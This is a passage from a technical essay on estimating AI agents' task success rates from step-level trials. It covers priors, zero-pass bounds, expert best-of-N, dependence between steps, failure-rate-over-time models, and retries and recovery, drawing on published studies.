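A Bayesian interval for the product is easier to compute. The evaluator draws a plausible true rate for each of the six steps from the distribution implied by that step's trials, multiplies the six draws, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95 percent of the products.

With uniform priors on the data-analysis steps, the interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.44, compared with the earlier 0.22 to 0.57, and the average falls from 0.35 to 0.28. A uniform prior has the same effect as adding one pass and one failure to each step's count. This changes 19/20 to 20/22, a small reduction for one step that compounds over six.

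Berry explained the cause in 1972. A uniform prior on the success rate of each of r steps implies an average success rate of (1/2)^r for the whole chain before any testing, or 1 in 64 for six steps, even though the prior looks neutral. Berry considered this unrealistic for most systems in which every part has to work, and used it to warn against "the blind use of a Bayesian approach".

 

Berry also considers priors that favor high rates more strongly as the number of parts grows, which keeps the average for the whole chain plausible. One version adds extra passes to each step's count, one for every step in the chain. For six steps, the average before testing is (7/8)⁶, or 0.45, and the estimate for the data-analysis workflow becomes 0.38. Since the choice of prior alone can move the estimate from 0.28 to 0.38, an evaluator should state the prior and show the result under at least one other.

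### Steps that the agent never passes

When an agent fails every trial of a step, the measured rate is zero, and so is the product of the step rates. But a few failures don't show that success is impossible, so an upper limit is more informative. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95 percent upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call 3/n the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends it for samples of more than 30. With ten trials, the rule gives 30 percent and the exact limit is 26 percent.

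If only one step has no passes, multiplying the upper limit for that step by the other steps' rates gives an approximate upper limit for the whole task. For example, if the agent had failed all 20 trials of the fit step, the upper limit for that step would be 14 percent. The other five rates multiply to 0.58, so the end-to-end success rate would probably be below about 8 percent. This treats the other five rates as exact, which is acceptable when most of the uncertainty comes from the fit step.

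The estimated success rate becomes much smaller when several steps have no passes. In Phuong and colleagues' "Implement paper" test, the agents had ten failures and no passes at each of four milestones. With a uniform prior, the average success rate for each of these steps is 1/12, and multiplying the four averages gives 1 in 20,736. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues report that the published upper limit was below 1 in 2,700. The true rate should have only a 2.5 percent probability of exceeding that limit.

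They point out that this limit depends on the prior and doesn't guarantee how often the method will be wrong for a given agent. Their own approach uses no prior. If the success rate at every step is 8.8 percent, the probability of forty failures is 1 in 40. Among the combinations of rates that make forty failures at least this likely, equal rates give the largest product, 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. The guarantee holds only if the evaluator fixes the number of trials in advance and claims no limit if any trial passes. Limits for an agent that can try many times also depend on the consequences of each failure for the agent.

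All these figures depend heavily on how many steps the evaluator chose. The table shows the same 40 failures spread over different numbers of steps, with a uniform prior on each step's success rate.

| Steps | Failures per step | Average before any trials | Average after 40 failures |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 42 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 484 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 20,736 |
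| 8 | 5 | 1 in 256 | 1 in 5.8 million |

With eight steps and ten failures at each, the average would be 1 in 430 million. This figure comes from only 80 failures and no passes, so it is weaker evidence that the agent can't do the task than it appears. It is so low mostly because more factors are multiplied together, each of them small because the agent has never passed that step. An evaluator who wanted a reassuringly low number could get one by dividing the task into more steps.

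The prior matters far more here than it did for the data-analysis workflow, because there are too few trials to outweigh either prior. With the alternative prior based on Berry's, ten failures at each of four steps give an estimated success rate of 1 in 105 instead of 1 in 20,736.

Multiplying the rates also assumes that success at one step does not make success at the next much more likely than it was in the separate trials. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work on system testing that drops this assumption. Applying that work's method to the 40 failures gives an upper limit of about 9 percent, roughly what 40 failed whole runs would give, so in that case dividing the task into steps gains nothing.

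The report of such a test should begin with the observed counts, "no passes in ten trials at any of four steps", because the estimate of 1 in 20,736 is mostly a consequence of assumptions. An evaluator who can run more trials can split a step at an intermediate state that the agent sometimes reaches. If there is no such state, dividing the extra trials equally is sensible. For records with no passes, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that the most efficient plans approach an equal split among the steps that still limit the agent.

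Which end of the interval to emphasize depends on the decision. The upper limit matters most for a dangerous task, where underestimating the success rate is usually the worse mistake, and the lower limit matters most for a product that customers will rely on. Parulekar and Liu account for this by evaluating rare-event methods with a score that can penalize underestimates and overestimates differently.

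### Expert best-of-N

Phuong and colleagues proposed another fallback for steps that an agent never passes, in which a human expert helps the agent through and the amount of help determines the estimate. They call it expert best-of-N. Each time the agent is due to act:

1. the model generates N possible actions;
2. software sorts them by how probable the model considers each one;
3. the expert goes down the list and picks the first action that seems to make progress;
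4. the agent carries out that action and continues.

A pick at rank i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), so a first-rank pick counts as 1/2, a second-rank pick as 1/6 and a third-rank pick as 1/12. If the expert's picks have ranks 1, 1 and 3, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 = 1/48.

The formula comes from information theory, where an event with probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits of information. The method treats 1/(i(i + 1)) as the probability that the useful action is at rank i. These probabilities add up to 1 over all ranks and fall as the rank gets worse, so the expert supplies more information by choosing an action that the model ranked lower. The method assumes these probabilities for convenience, and they don't measure how often the agent would choose the action on its own.

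The problem is clearest when every action the model generates is good. The expert always picks the first one, so the agent needs no help, but each pick still halves the estimated success rate. After ten actions, the estimate is 1 in 1,024.

The formula can underestimate just as badly at the other end of the list. If only the last of 16 actions makes progress, the agent would have chosen a useful action about one time in 16, but the formula gives 1/272.

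Højmark and colleagues tested the method on their ten tasks, with 16 possible actions at each point and three guided runs per task. They compared the results with the share of 100 unaided runs that reached a correct final answer. The method underestimated the success rate on every task:

| Task | Unaided runs that succeeded | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Repeatedly double a number | 96% | 0.4% |
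| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 0.2% |
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 79% | 0.4% |
| Write and reuse a Collatz sequence script | 76% | 13.8% |
| Modify a program, run it and modify it again | 3% | 0.8% |

The estimates don't rank the tasks correctly. The easiest of the ten tasks, repeated doubling, got a lower estimate than the hardest, modifying a program. The doubling task has eight milestones, and eight first-rank picks at 1/2 each give 1/256, or 0.4 percent, which matches its estimate. The researchers also left failed guided runs out of the averages, which can only have raised them.

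No simple rescaling would fix this. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial actions, such as printing "hello world", to the end of an easy task. Each one at least halves the estimate but hardly changes the true success rate. With enough of them, the easy task gets the same estimate as a hard one, so no formula that uses only the estimate can give the correct success rate for both.

They trace the error to the weight on each pick. In importance sampling, a statistical method that deliberately makes rare events more common, the correct weight is the event's true probability divided by its probability under the altered procedure. When almost any action would make progress, that weight should be close to 1, but the expert method never gives a pick a weight above 1/2.

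A more natural weight would be the share of generated actions that make progress, so that 8 useful actions out of 10 count as 0.8. The expert would then have to judge every action instead of stopping at the first good one. The result would still be wrong if the agent could recover from actions the expert had rejected, or if the chosen action left the agent in a better position than the other useful actions would have.

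Expert guidance needs no milestones, and it can bring out behavior that unaided runs would almost never show. But an expert has to review many actions in every run, so the method is expensive to repeat. It is more useful for finding where an agent gets stuck and what help gets it moving again than for supplying a missing factor in a product estimate.

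## How dependence between steps biases the estimate

The product of the steps' conditional success rates is exact, however strongly the steps depend on one another. Errors arise when the evaluator multiplies other rates, usually because too few whole runs reach the late steps. The evaluator may instead use each step's isolated rate or its overall rate, which is the share of all whole runs that pass the step, whether or not they passed the others. Whether the product is then too high or too low depends on how the steps' outcomes are related and how much the agent's working conditions change during a run.

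### From two steps to many

Suppose an agent attempts both of two steps in every run and passes them at overall rates p₁ and p₂. By the definition of covariance,

P(both) = p₁p₂ + covariance.

The product p₁p₂ is too low if runs that pass the first step are more likely than other runs to pass the second (positive covariance), and too high if they are less likely to (negative covariance).

Lin and colleagues write the covariance as ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)), where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. If both success rates are 0.90, a correlation of 0.3 raises the chance of passing both steps by 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.027, from 0.81 to about 0.84. Perfect correlation raises it to 0.90. Negative correlation can lower it only to 0.80, because an agent that fails each step in 10 percent of runs fails at least one of them in at most 20 percent.

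With three or more steps, the correlations between pairs of steps no longer determine whether the product of the step success rates is too high or too low. Suppose 40 percent of runs fail all three steps of a task, 20 percent fail only the first, 20 percent only the second and 20 percent only the third. The agent passes each step in 40 percent of runs and both steps of any pair in 20 percent. Every pair is positively correlated, since 0.20 is more than 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. But no run passes all three steps, so the product, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, is too high.

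What matters is whether passing *all* the earlier steps makes the next one more likely. Let p be a step's overall rate, R the chance of passing every earlier step, and ρ the correlation between passing this step and passing every earlier one. Lin and colleagues show that

conditional rate = p + ρ√(p(1 − p)) × √((1 − R)/R).

If ρ is zero or positive at every step, the product of the overall step rates cannot overestimate the success rate on the whole task. The last factor grows as R shrinks, so a weak correlation changes the conditional rate more at later steps. With p = 0.90 and ρ = 0.1, the conditional rate is 0.93 when half of the runs have passed every earlier step and 0.99 when only a tenth have.

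Few studies have measured this dependence directly. Lin and colleagues found a positive correlation between step outcomes in both models they tested on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Multiplying the steps' overall success rates underestimated the task success rate at every length beyond a few steps. When they chained separate questions together, the correlation was distinguishable from zero in only one of four conditions, and barely so. The dependence may have been stronger in ALFWorld because later steps there directly use the results of earlier actions.

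### Mixed difficulty

Steps can be dependent even if no step affects another. Suppose half the instances of a ten-step task are easy, with a success rate of 0.99 at every step, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.81. Within each instance the steps are independent. An evaluator who picks a new instance at random for every trial measures 0.90 at each step and gets a product of 0.90^10, or 0.35. The true end-to-end success rate is

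½ × 0.99^10 + ½ × 0.81^10 = ½ × 0.90 + ½ × 0.12 = 0.51.

The product is too low because hard instances drop out of the whole runs early, and the runs that remain are mostly easy ones:

| Step | Easy instances among the runs that reach it | Conditional success rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 69% | 0.93 |
| 10 | 86% | 0.96 |

The conditional success rate rises along the workflow even though the agent's rate on each instance never changes. The error also grows with the number of steps. Over 20 steps, the product of the step rates is 0.12, while the true success rate is 0.42.

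An evaluator can remove this bias by multiplying the step success rates within each instance and then averaging the products. If the evaluator knows which instances are easy, this gives 0.90 for those and 0.12 for the others, and the average across all instances is correct. Multilevel splitting does the same without difficulty labels, because each saved state belongs to a particular instance.

Mixed difficulty can also make the product too high, if the instances that are easy at one step tend to be hard at another. For example, a large dataset might be slow and error-prone to clean but give more reliable estimates once it is clean. Suppose an agent's success rates on a two-step task are 0.99 at the first step and 0.81 at the second on half the instances, and the reverse on the other half. The average rate is 0.90 at both steps, which gives a product of 0.81, but the agent's chance of passing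 both steps is only about 0.80 on every instance.

Agents' results suggest that mixed difficulty is common. METR, a research organization, measures how long people take to complete tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents, often several times each. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of these repeated runs. In 83 percent of cases, an agent's runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed, whereas about 60 percent would be expected if the runs were independent. Much of what makes a task easy or hard for a given agent is therefore something other than its length.

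### Long context and earlier mistakes

A different error occurs when the agent's work gets harder as a run goes on. Suppose an agent passes the first of ten steps 95 percent of the time, and its conditional success rate falls by one percentage point at each later step, to 86 percent at the tenth. Its end-to-end success rate is 0.95 × 0.94 × … × 0.86, or 0.37. If the evaluator tests each step in a fresh conversation and measures 0.95 every time, multiplying the step rates gives an estimate of 0.60.

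The estimate can be too high even when the outcomes of the steps are uncorrelated, because success rates measured on isolated steps are too high for the conditions the agent faces late in a whole run. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites research in which web agents succeeded on 40 to 50 percent of tasks in short versions, but on fewer than 10 percent when the same tasks came within a longer history of interaction. The agents mostly lost track of the goal or got stuck in loops, even though the information they needed was still in their context.

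Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment, reported in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, that separates the effect of a long history from the effect of mistakes in it. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If accuracy had stayed at 99 percent per turn, 86 percent of runs would have been free of mistakes by then.

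Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which shows the effect of length alone. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a history full of mistakes includes more mistakes.

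Larger models were less affected by the length of the task, but no less affected by earlier mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but still got worse as the errors in it increased. Qwen3 models that reason before each answer stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. In models without such reasoning, removing the earlier turns from the context reduced the effect of earlier mistakes, but asking the models to check their own answers did not fully eliminate it.

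Length and self-conditioning bias the product of the step success rates in opposite directions. Suppose an agent passes each of ten steps 95 percent of the time if it has made no mistakes so far, and 60 percent of the time after any mistake. If a single failure ruins the task, the end-to-end success rate is 0.95^10, or 0.60, because a successful run never contains the mistakes that cause self-conditioning. But the overall success rate at each step includes runs that have already failed, and it falls from 0.95 at the first step to 0.82 at the tenth. The product of these ten rates is 0.28. An evaluator who lets agents continue after a failure and then multiplies the overall rates gets an estimate that is too low, because it counts the effect of each failure several times.

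Self-conditioning therefore cannot explain why Qwen3-32B made its first mistake so early. Something else must have changed during the run, such as the length of the history or the size of the running total. Self-conditioning affects the end-to-end success rate only through mistakes that do not end the run, such as flaws a grader misses and errors the agent could still repair.

Tests of single steps can miss the part of the work that a long history damages. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave models from the same Qwen3 family an easier running task, which was only to add one to a written counter. Inserting blocks of text into the context harmed the models' counting far more than their processing of the current item, so a test of that processing alone would have found little wrong.

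In full-scale tasks, early mistakes often survive to the end. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues used a language model to trace 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to the original mistake, based on the runs' records. The median mistake occurred 18 percent of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. These runs show why later steps can fail together, since several may rely on the same wrong belief. Because the study included only failed runs, it doesn't show how often agents notice a mistake and recover.

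### Limits that hold under any dependence

An evaluator who knows the overall success rate on each step, but not how the steps depend on each other, can still bound the chance of passing every step. It is at most the lowest of the step success rates, because every run that passes all the steps also passes the step with that rate. It is at least one minus the sum of the failure rates, because the share of runs with at least one failure is largest when no run fails more than one step.

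Suppose the six rates in the data-analysis example were overall rates instead of conditional ones. The failure rates would be 0.05, 0.10, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, which add up to 0.90. The chance of passing all six steps would then lie between 0.10 and 0.60:

| How the failures fall | Chance of passing all six steps |
|---|---:|
| No run fails more than one step | 0.10 |
| The steps are independent | 0.35 |
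| Every run that fails any step also fails the fit step | 0.60 |

Such a range is too wide for most decisions, and it can be even wider for long workflows. With ten steps at 0.90 each, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.90.

The limits are more useful when failures are rare. For ten steps with success rates of 0.99 each, the product is 0.904 and the limits are 0.90 and 0.99, so the product can be too high by less than half a percentage point but too low by almost nine points. When an agent is reliable at every step, dependence alone can hardly make the product too high. However, the limits assume that the step rates are correct. If each rate comes from a fresh conversation and the agent does worse in a long one, the true success rate can be below the lower limit.

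### Why calibrated confidence does not compose

An evaluator might ask the agent how confident it is at each step and multiply the answers, instead of running trials. An agent's confidence is calibrated if it passes 80 percent of the steps on which it reports 0.8, and the same holds for every other confidence level. Lin and colleagues prove that the product can be too high or too low for the whole task even when confidence is perfectly calibrated at every step.

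Their proof uses the coin toss described earlier. An agent that reports a confidence of 0.5 at each of the two steps is perfectly calibrated, but the product of 0.25 is too low if both steps succeed on heads (perfect positive correlation) and too high if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails (perfect negative correlation).

The example with opposite sides depends on what counts as passing. Under a stricter rule, a step passes only if a correct final result is still possible. The first step then never passes, because its success guarantees that the second will fail, and a confidence of 0.5 is no longer calibrated. Lin and colleagues point out that this rule makes the step outcomes compose correctly, but that applying it during a run requires the grader to know whether success is still possible, which is close to what the evaluator wanted to estimate.

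They also give a limit on how far the product of overall rates can be from the chance of passing every step:

error ≤ sum, from the second step on, of |conditional rate − overall rate|.

In the ten-step example of mixed difficulty, the overall rate is 0.90 at every step, and the conditional rate rises from 0.91 at the second step to 0.96 at the tenth. The differences add up to a limit of 0.36, while the actual error is 0.51 − 0.35 = 0.16. The limit is loose because it counts the error at each step in full, even though an error late in the workflow affects only the few runs that get that far. In a typical case with 20 steps, Lin and colleagues calculate that the limit exceeds 1, and is therefore uninformative, once the correlation between each step and a clean record reaches about 0.13. Calculating the limit also requires the conditional rates, which an evaluator could instead multiply to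 get the task's success rate directly.

The limit applies to overall rates, not to the confidences an agent reports, which vary from run to run. Even a calibrated agent's confidences match the overall rate only on average. Still, if each step is at least as likely to succeed when all earlier steps have succeeded as it is overall, the product of the overall rates is too low. So when the product of an agent's confidences is far above its success rate, positive dependence alone cannot explain the gap, and the evaluator should check whether the agent is overconfident at individual steps.

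### A mistaken bound for correlated errors

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, reach the opposite conclusion about positive correlation. Their appendix assumes that each of T steps fails with probability ε and that any two failures have a covariance of ρε², with ρ above zero. It correctly calculates that the number of failed steps then varies more between runs than it would if the steps were independent. From this it concludes that

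P(all steps succeed) ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2),

which is lower than the independent product and falls further as ρ rises.

The conclusion does not follow, because positive correlation can concentrate the same average number of failures in fewer runs, leaving more runs with none. In the extreme case, a single random draw at the start of the run decides whether all the steps succeed or all fail, with a 0.1 probability of failure. The agent then completes the task 90 percent of the time, however many steps it has. The covariance between any two failures is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so ρ is 9 in the paper's notation. For ten steps, the formula gives a maximum success rate of exp(−1 − 4.05), or 0.6 percent.

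A passage in the paper's main text has a similar problem. It puts the chance of failure on the order of ε × e^(ρT) or more. This bound grows without limit as tasks get longer, but a probability can't exceed 1.

The paper's measurements do not depend on this argument. Khanal and colleagues gave ten openly available models 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, and recorded 23,392 runs. With the standard agent setup, the average success rate fell from 76.3 percent on tasks that take people up to five minutes to 52.1 percent on tasks that take two hours or more.

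They also report that success fell faster than independent errors would predict, but if we treat each task of 30 minutes to two hours as four short ones, eight of the ten models did better than predicted. Qwen3 30B did worse. It succeeded on 75.8 percent of short tasks, which gives a prediction of 0.758⁴, or 33 percent, for the longer ones, and it achieved 22.2 percent. DeepSeek V3 achieved 84.8 percent on the longer tasks, above the 74 percent predicted from its 92.9 percent on short ones. The factor of four is also uncertain. By human working time it would be larger, which would lower the predictions, while some long document tasks take an agent only four to eight tool calls.

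Even a clear shortfall would not show that errors are positively correlated, because the steps in long tasks may be harder than those in shorter ones. As further evidence, Khanal and colleagues cite that GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first part in 1 percent of the shortest tasks and 25 percent of the longest. A failure in the first part cannot result from a failure in an earlier part, so this suggests that the first parts of the longest tasks are harder.

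### A constant failure rate per minute

The equal-rate formula p^n needs a count of steps, and people may divide the same task into ten steps or a hundred. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids the count by measuring a task in the minutes a person would need for it. Suppose an agent has the same small chance λ of failing in each of those minutes. Dividing a task of t minutes into n equal parts gives a success rate of about (1 − λt/n)^n, and as the parts get smaller this approaches

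S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h), where h = 0.693/λ.

The constant h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a half-life of two hours would complete a three-hour task with probability 2^(−1.5), or about 0.35.

The model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for a higher success rate. The length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, of its half-life, and the length for 99 percent should be about a seventieth. Ord compared this with METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, succeeded 50 percent of the time at 59 minutes and 80 percent at 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25 compared with the predicted 0.32. By eye, the half-life curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve,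 which has two parameters instead of one.

People's success rate fell more slowly than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20 percent of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would give 0.4 percent. (Ord's essay gives 6.25 percent, which is the value for six hours.) People may be better at correcting mistakes, but Ord notes that combining people of different ability would also slow the decline. Combining tasks of different difficulty has the same effect. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the rest. Its average success rate is 55 percent on one-hour tasks and 38 percent on two-hour tasks, which is higher than the 30 percent obtained by squaring 0.55. The failure rate appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task.

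Hamilton (2026) then fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

The constant s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant when κ is 1 and falls over time when κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and a κ of 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and withdrew the hypothesis of a constant rate.

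Zhao shows that the data cannot support the new conclusion either. A curve of success against task length reflects both how the risk of failure changes within a task and how much tasks differ from one another. If the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time is no more than a quarter of the length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates could produce METR's curve exactly. This condition held for 19 of the 20 models Zhao analyzed in METR's newer data release. The same curve could even come from tasks in which the failure rate rises as the task goes on.

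Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these cases. With a constant failure rate, the chance that two independent runs of a task both succeed is e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−2λt), the same as the chance that one run succeeds at a task twice as long. This is true for every λ, so it is also true of the average over a mixture of tasks. If the failure rate falls within a task, doubling the length less than doubles the risk, so the task on which one run is as likely to succeed as both shorter runs must be more than twice as long. If the failure rate rises, that task is less than twice as long.

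In METR's data, the matching task for the typical leading model was only about 1.3 times as long in the older release and 1.4 times in the newer one, which suggests a rising failure rate. No model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. The evidence for a rising rate is firmer in the older release, where all five leading models showed one even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, which rules out correlations from running them together. In the newer release, the evidence of a rising rate disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao excluded tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured.

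The test itself assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task is like a short one that continues. If long tasks are harder per minute from the start, the data look the same as if the agent got worse during each task. Zhao concludes that separating these explanations requires experiments that cut the same task off at several lengths. An evaluator who has divided a workflow into steps can do this by recording, for each instance, how often repeated runs reach each milestone.

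Until then, estimates far from the 50 percent point remain sensitive to modeling choices. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit about equally well, with each fitting better for seven models, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve makes the task length for 99 percent success only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, refitted the data with a separate difficulty for each task. According to Zhao, the length for 80 percent success then differed by about a factor of ten, depending on whether it described a typical task or the average over all tasks. Modeling choices also affect the 50 percent lengths. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake shortened them by up to 20 percent for recent models.

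## Allowing for retries and recovery

An agent that fails a step may notice and try again. Suppose an agent passes a step on 90 percent of first attempts, notices 80 percent of its failures, and is as likely to pass on a second attempt as on the first. With one retry, its success rate on the step is

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.972.

Over ten such steps, the product rises from 0.9^10, or 0.35, to 0.972^10, or 0.75.

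An evaluator should make this correction only if the trials ended at the first failed attempt. If each trial let the agent check its work and try again, as it could in a whole run, the measured rate already includes retries, and correcting it would count them twice.

Further retries add little, because the agent never retries a failure it doesn't notice. Even with unlimited retries, the success rate per step in this example is 0.9/(1 − 0.1 × 0.8), or 0.978, and the product over ten steps is 0.80. False alarms reduce the gain from retrying. If the agent also mistakes 10 percent of its correct work for failures and redoes it, the rate per step with one retry is 0.963 and the product is 0.69.

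### What a retry needs

**The agent has to notice the failure.** In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into the tools that six models used on 24 multi-step tasks. When a tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials. They did so in only 58.8 percent of trials when the tool returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials in which the tool had worked, so some of the apparent detections were probably luck.

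At these detection rates, the ten-step product in the example would be 0.84 for explicit errors and 0.62 for plausible wrong values. Adding an instruction to check every result made no clear difference to detection, but Kraishan tried this on only one pair of models. All six models, which include Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind the best models of late 2026.

**The failure has to be reversible.** In the same experiment, two runs without faults ended in the same state 63.3 percent of the time. After a timeout, the figure was 59.6 percent, which is within normal variation. After a tool became unavailable, it fell to 39.9 percent, because calling a missing tool again does not restore it.

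A retry can also do damage. Wang and colleagues cite the UndoBench benchmark, in which simply retrying an action after losing its confirmation duplicated the action's effects in 53 percent of trials, which for a payment would mean charging the customer twice. An evaluator who resets the environment between attempts would never see this duplication.

**A retry does not help if it is bound to fail for the same reason as the first attempt.** If the agent in the example passes only half of its second attempts, the step rate is 0.94 and the ten-step product is 0.54. If it fails only on instances it cannot do, retrying does not help at all. Wang and colleagues cite an older test of a coding agent in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time overall, but only 57.2 percent after a failed edit.

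Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHorizon*, found that extra attempts achieve much less than independence would predict. They tested five models on business workflows in areas such as finance and logistics, and recorded how often an agent that had failed a check on one part of the work later passed it:

| Tasks | Passed within three further checks | Passed within seven | Expected within seven if independent |
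|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shortest | 84.4% | 87.9% | 99% |
| Longest | 69.6% | 73.0% | 94% |

The last column gives the result expected if every further check has the same chance of success, calculated from the three-check figure. For the shortest tasks, 15.6 percent of failures remain after three checks, so about 1 percent (0.156^(7/3)) should remain after seven. The actual remainder is much larger, which suggests that some failures nearly always recur. Some agents may also have stopped before using all seven checks.

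Retries also use up budget. Among runs that had a failure early enough, Liu and colleagues compared two limits on tool calls. The tighter limit was the number of calls in a reference solution, and the looser limit added half the number of calls that the reference solution used for business operations. The looser limit raised task success from 13.6 to 70.8 percent on the shortest tasks and from 5.3 to 27.4 percent on the longest. A step success rate that includes retries therefore applies only to the budget under which the evaluator measured it.

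Recovery is hard to measure by restarting agents from failed states. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 12 failed command-line tasks and had three models retry the work, verify it or hand it to a replacement agent. They picked the best option after one run of each, and in separate runs the chosen option succeeded only 1.4 to 8.3 percent of the time, depending on the model. However, the model did not follow the required recovery procedure in 487 of the 864 runs, so the low rates may reflect the procedure more than whether the tasks were still recoverable.

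### A model of recovery over a long run

An agent doesn't always correct an error at the step where it occurs. It may carry a wrong figure through several steps before noticing it. Wang and colleagues describe this with a model in which a run is always in one of three states: clean, contaminated (carrying an error that the agent can still correct) or irreversibly failed. At each step:

- a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q;
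- a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated;
- a failed run stays failed.

The values q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 illustrate the model and are not measurements of any agent. The table gives the results after 100 steps for several recovery rates.

| Recovery rate r | Errors that eventually cause failure | Runs that have not failed | Runs that end clean |
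|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% | 11% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 31% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 17% | 64% | 58% |
| 0.50 | 9% | 77% | 73% |

The recovery rate matters so much because it determines what share of errors lead to failure. A contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails, and it fails with probability b/(r + b). At each step, a clean run therefore has a probability of about q × b/(r + b) of making an error that ends in failure. Raising r from 0 to 0.25 cuts this from 0.03 to 0.005, about the same effect as making one-sixth as many errors.

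The model also shows how a product estimate can be too low. Suppose an evaluator grades every step and counts a run as failed at its first error. If the measured step rate is 0.97, the product over 100 steps is 0.05. But with r = 0.25, 58 percent of runs end clean, and in nearly all of these the agent made an error and later corrected it, so the product leaves them out. Coarser steps reduce this problem because a step that ends at a milestone several actions later gives the agent time to correct its errors before the evaluator grades it.

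A single recovery rate may be too simple. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses separate rates for errors that the software rejects and errors that produce no error message, which fits Kraishan's finding that agents notice explicit errors more often. In the paper's model, the loss of accuracy is the share of contaminated runs multiplied by how much contamination harms each step. The same loss could come from mild contamination in many runs or severe contamination in a few, so the recovery rate cannot be inferred from accuracy alone.

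Recovery also requires more than a change of plan. In 34 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the agent responded to an error but never fully removed it. Typically, it planned a different next action but kept the mistaken belief that had caused the error. A language model judged that in 35 runs, restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough. In 56 others, the mistake was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. Because all 95 runs failed, they cannot be used to estimate r.

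### Self-recovery and task completion

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,259 runs, both successful and failed, by agents using desktop applications and websites. Language models marked the errors, and researchers checked every annotation. The agents corrected 725 of 1,403 errors (52 percent) without outside help. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and browser tasks and three on a separate set of web tasks, but the longest took 78.

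On the desktop and browser tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6 percent of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9 percent. An evaluator therefore can't use one model's recovery rate to correct another model's step rates.

Duan and colleagues then compared recovery with the final outcome in the 727 runs that contained at least one error:

| Errors corrected during the run | Tasks completed |
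|---|---:|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

It is tempting to conclude that recovering from every error triples an agent's chance of success, but the agents' tasks were not equally hard. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and that recovery has no effect on completion. On easy tasks, agents correct all their errors in 80 percent of runs and complete 70 percent of tasks. On hard ones, they correct all their errors in 20 percent of runs and complete 10 percent of tasks. Most runs with full recovery are then on easy tasks, so their completion rate is

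0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.58,

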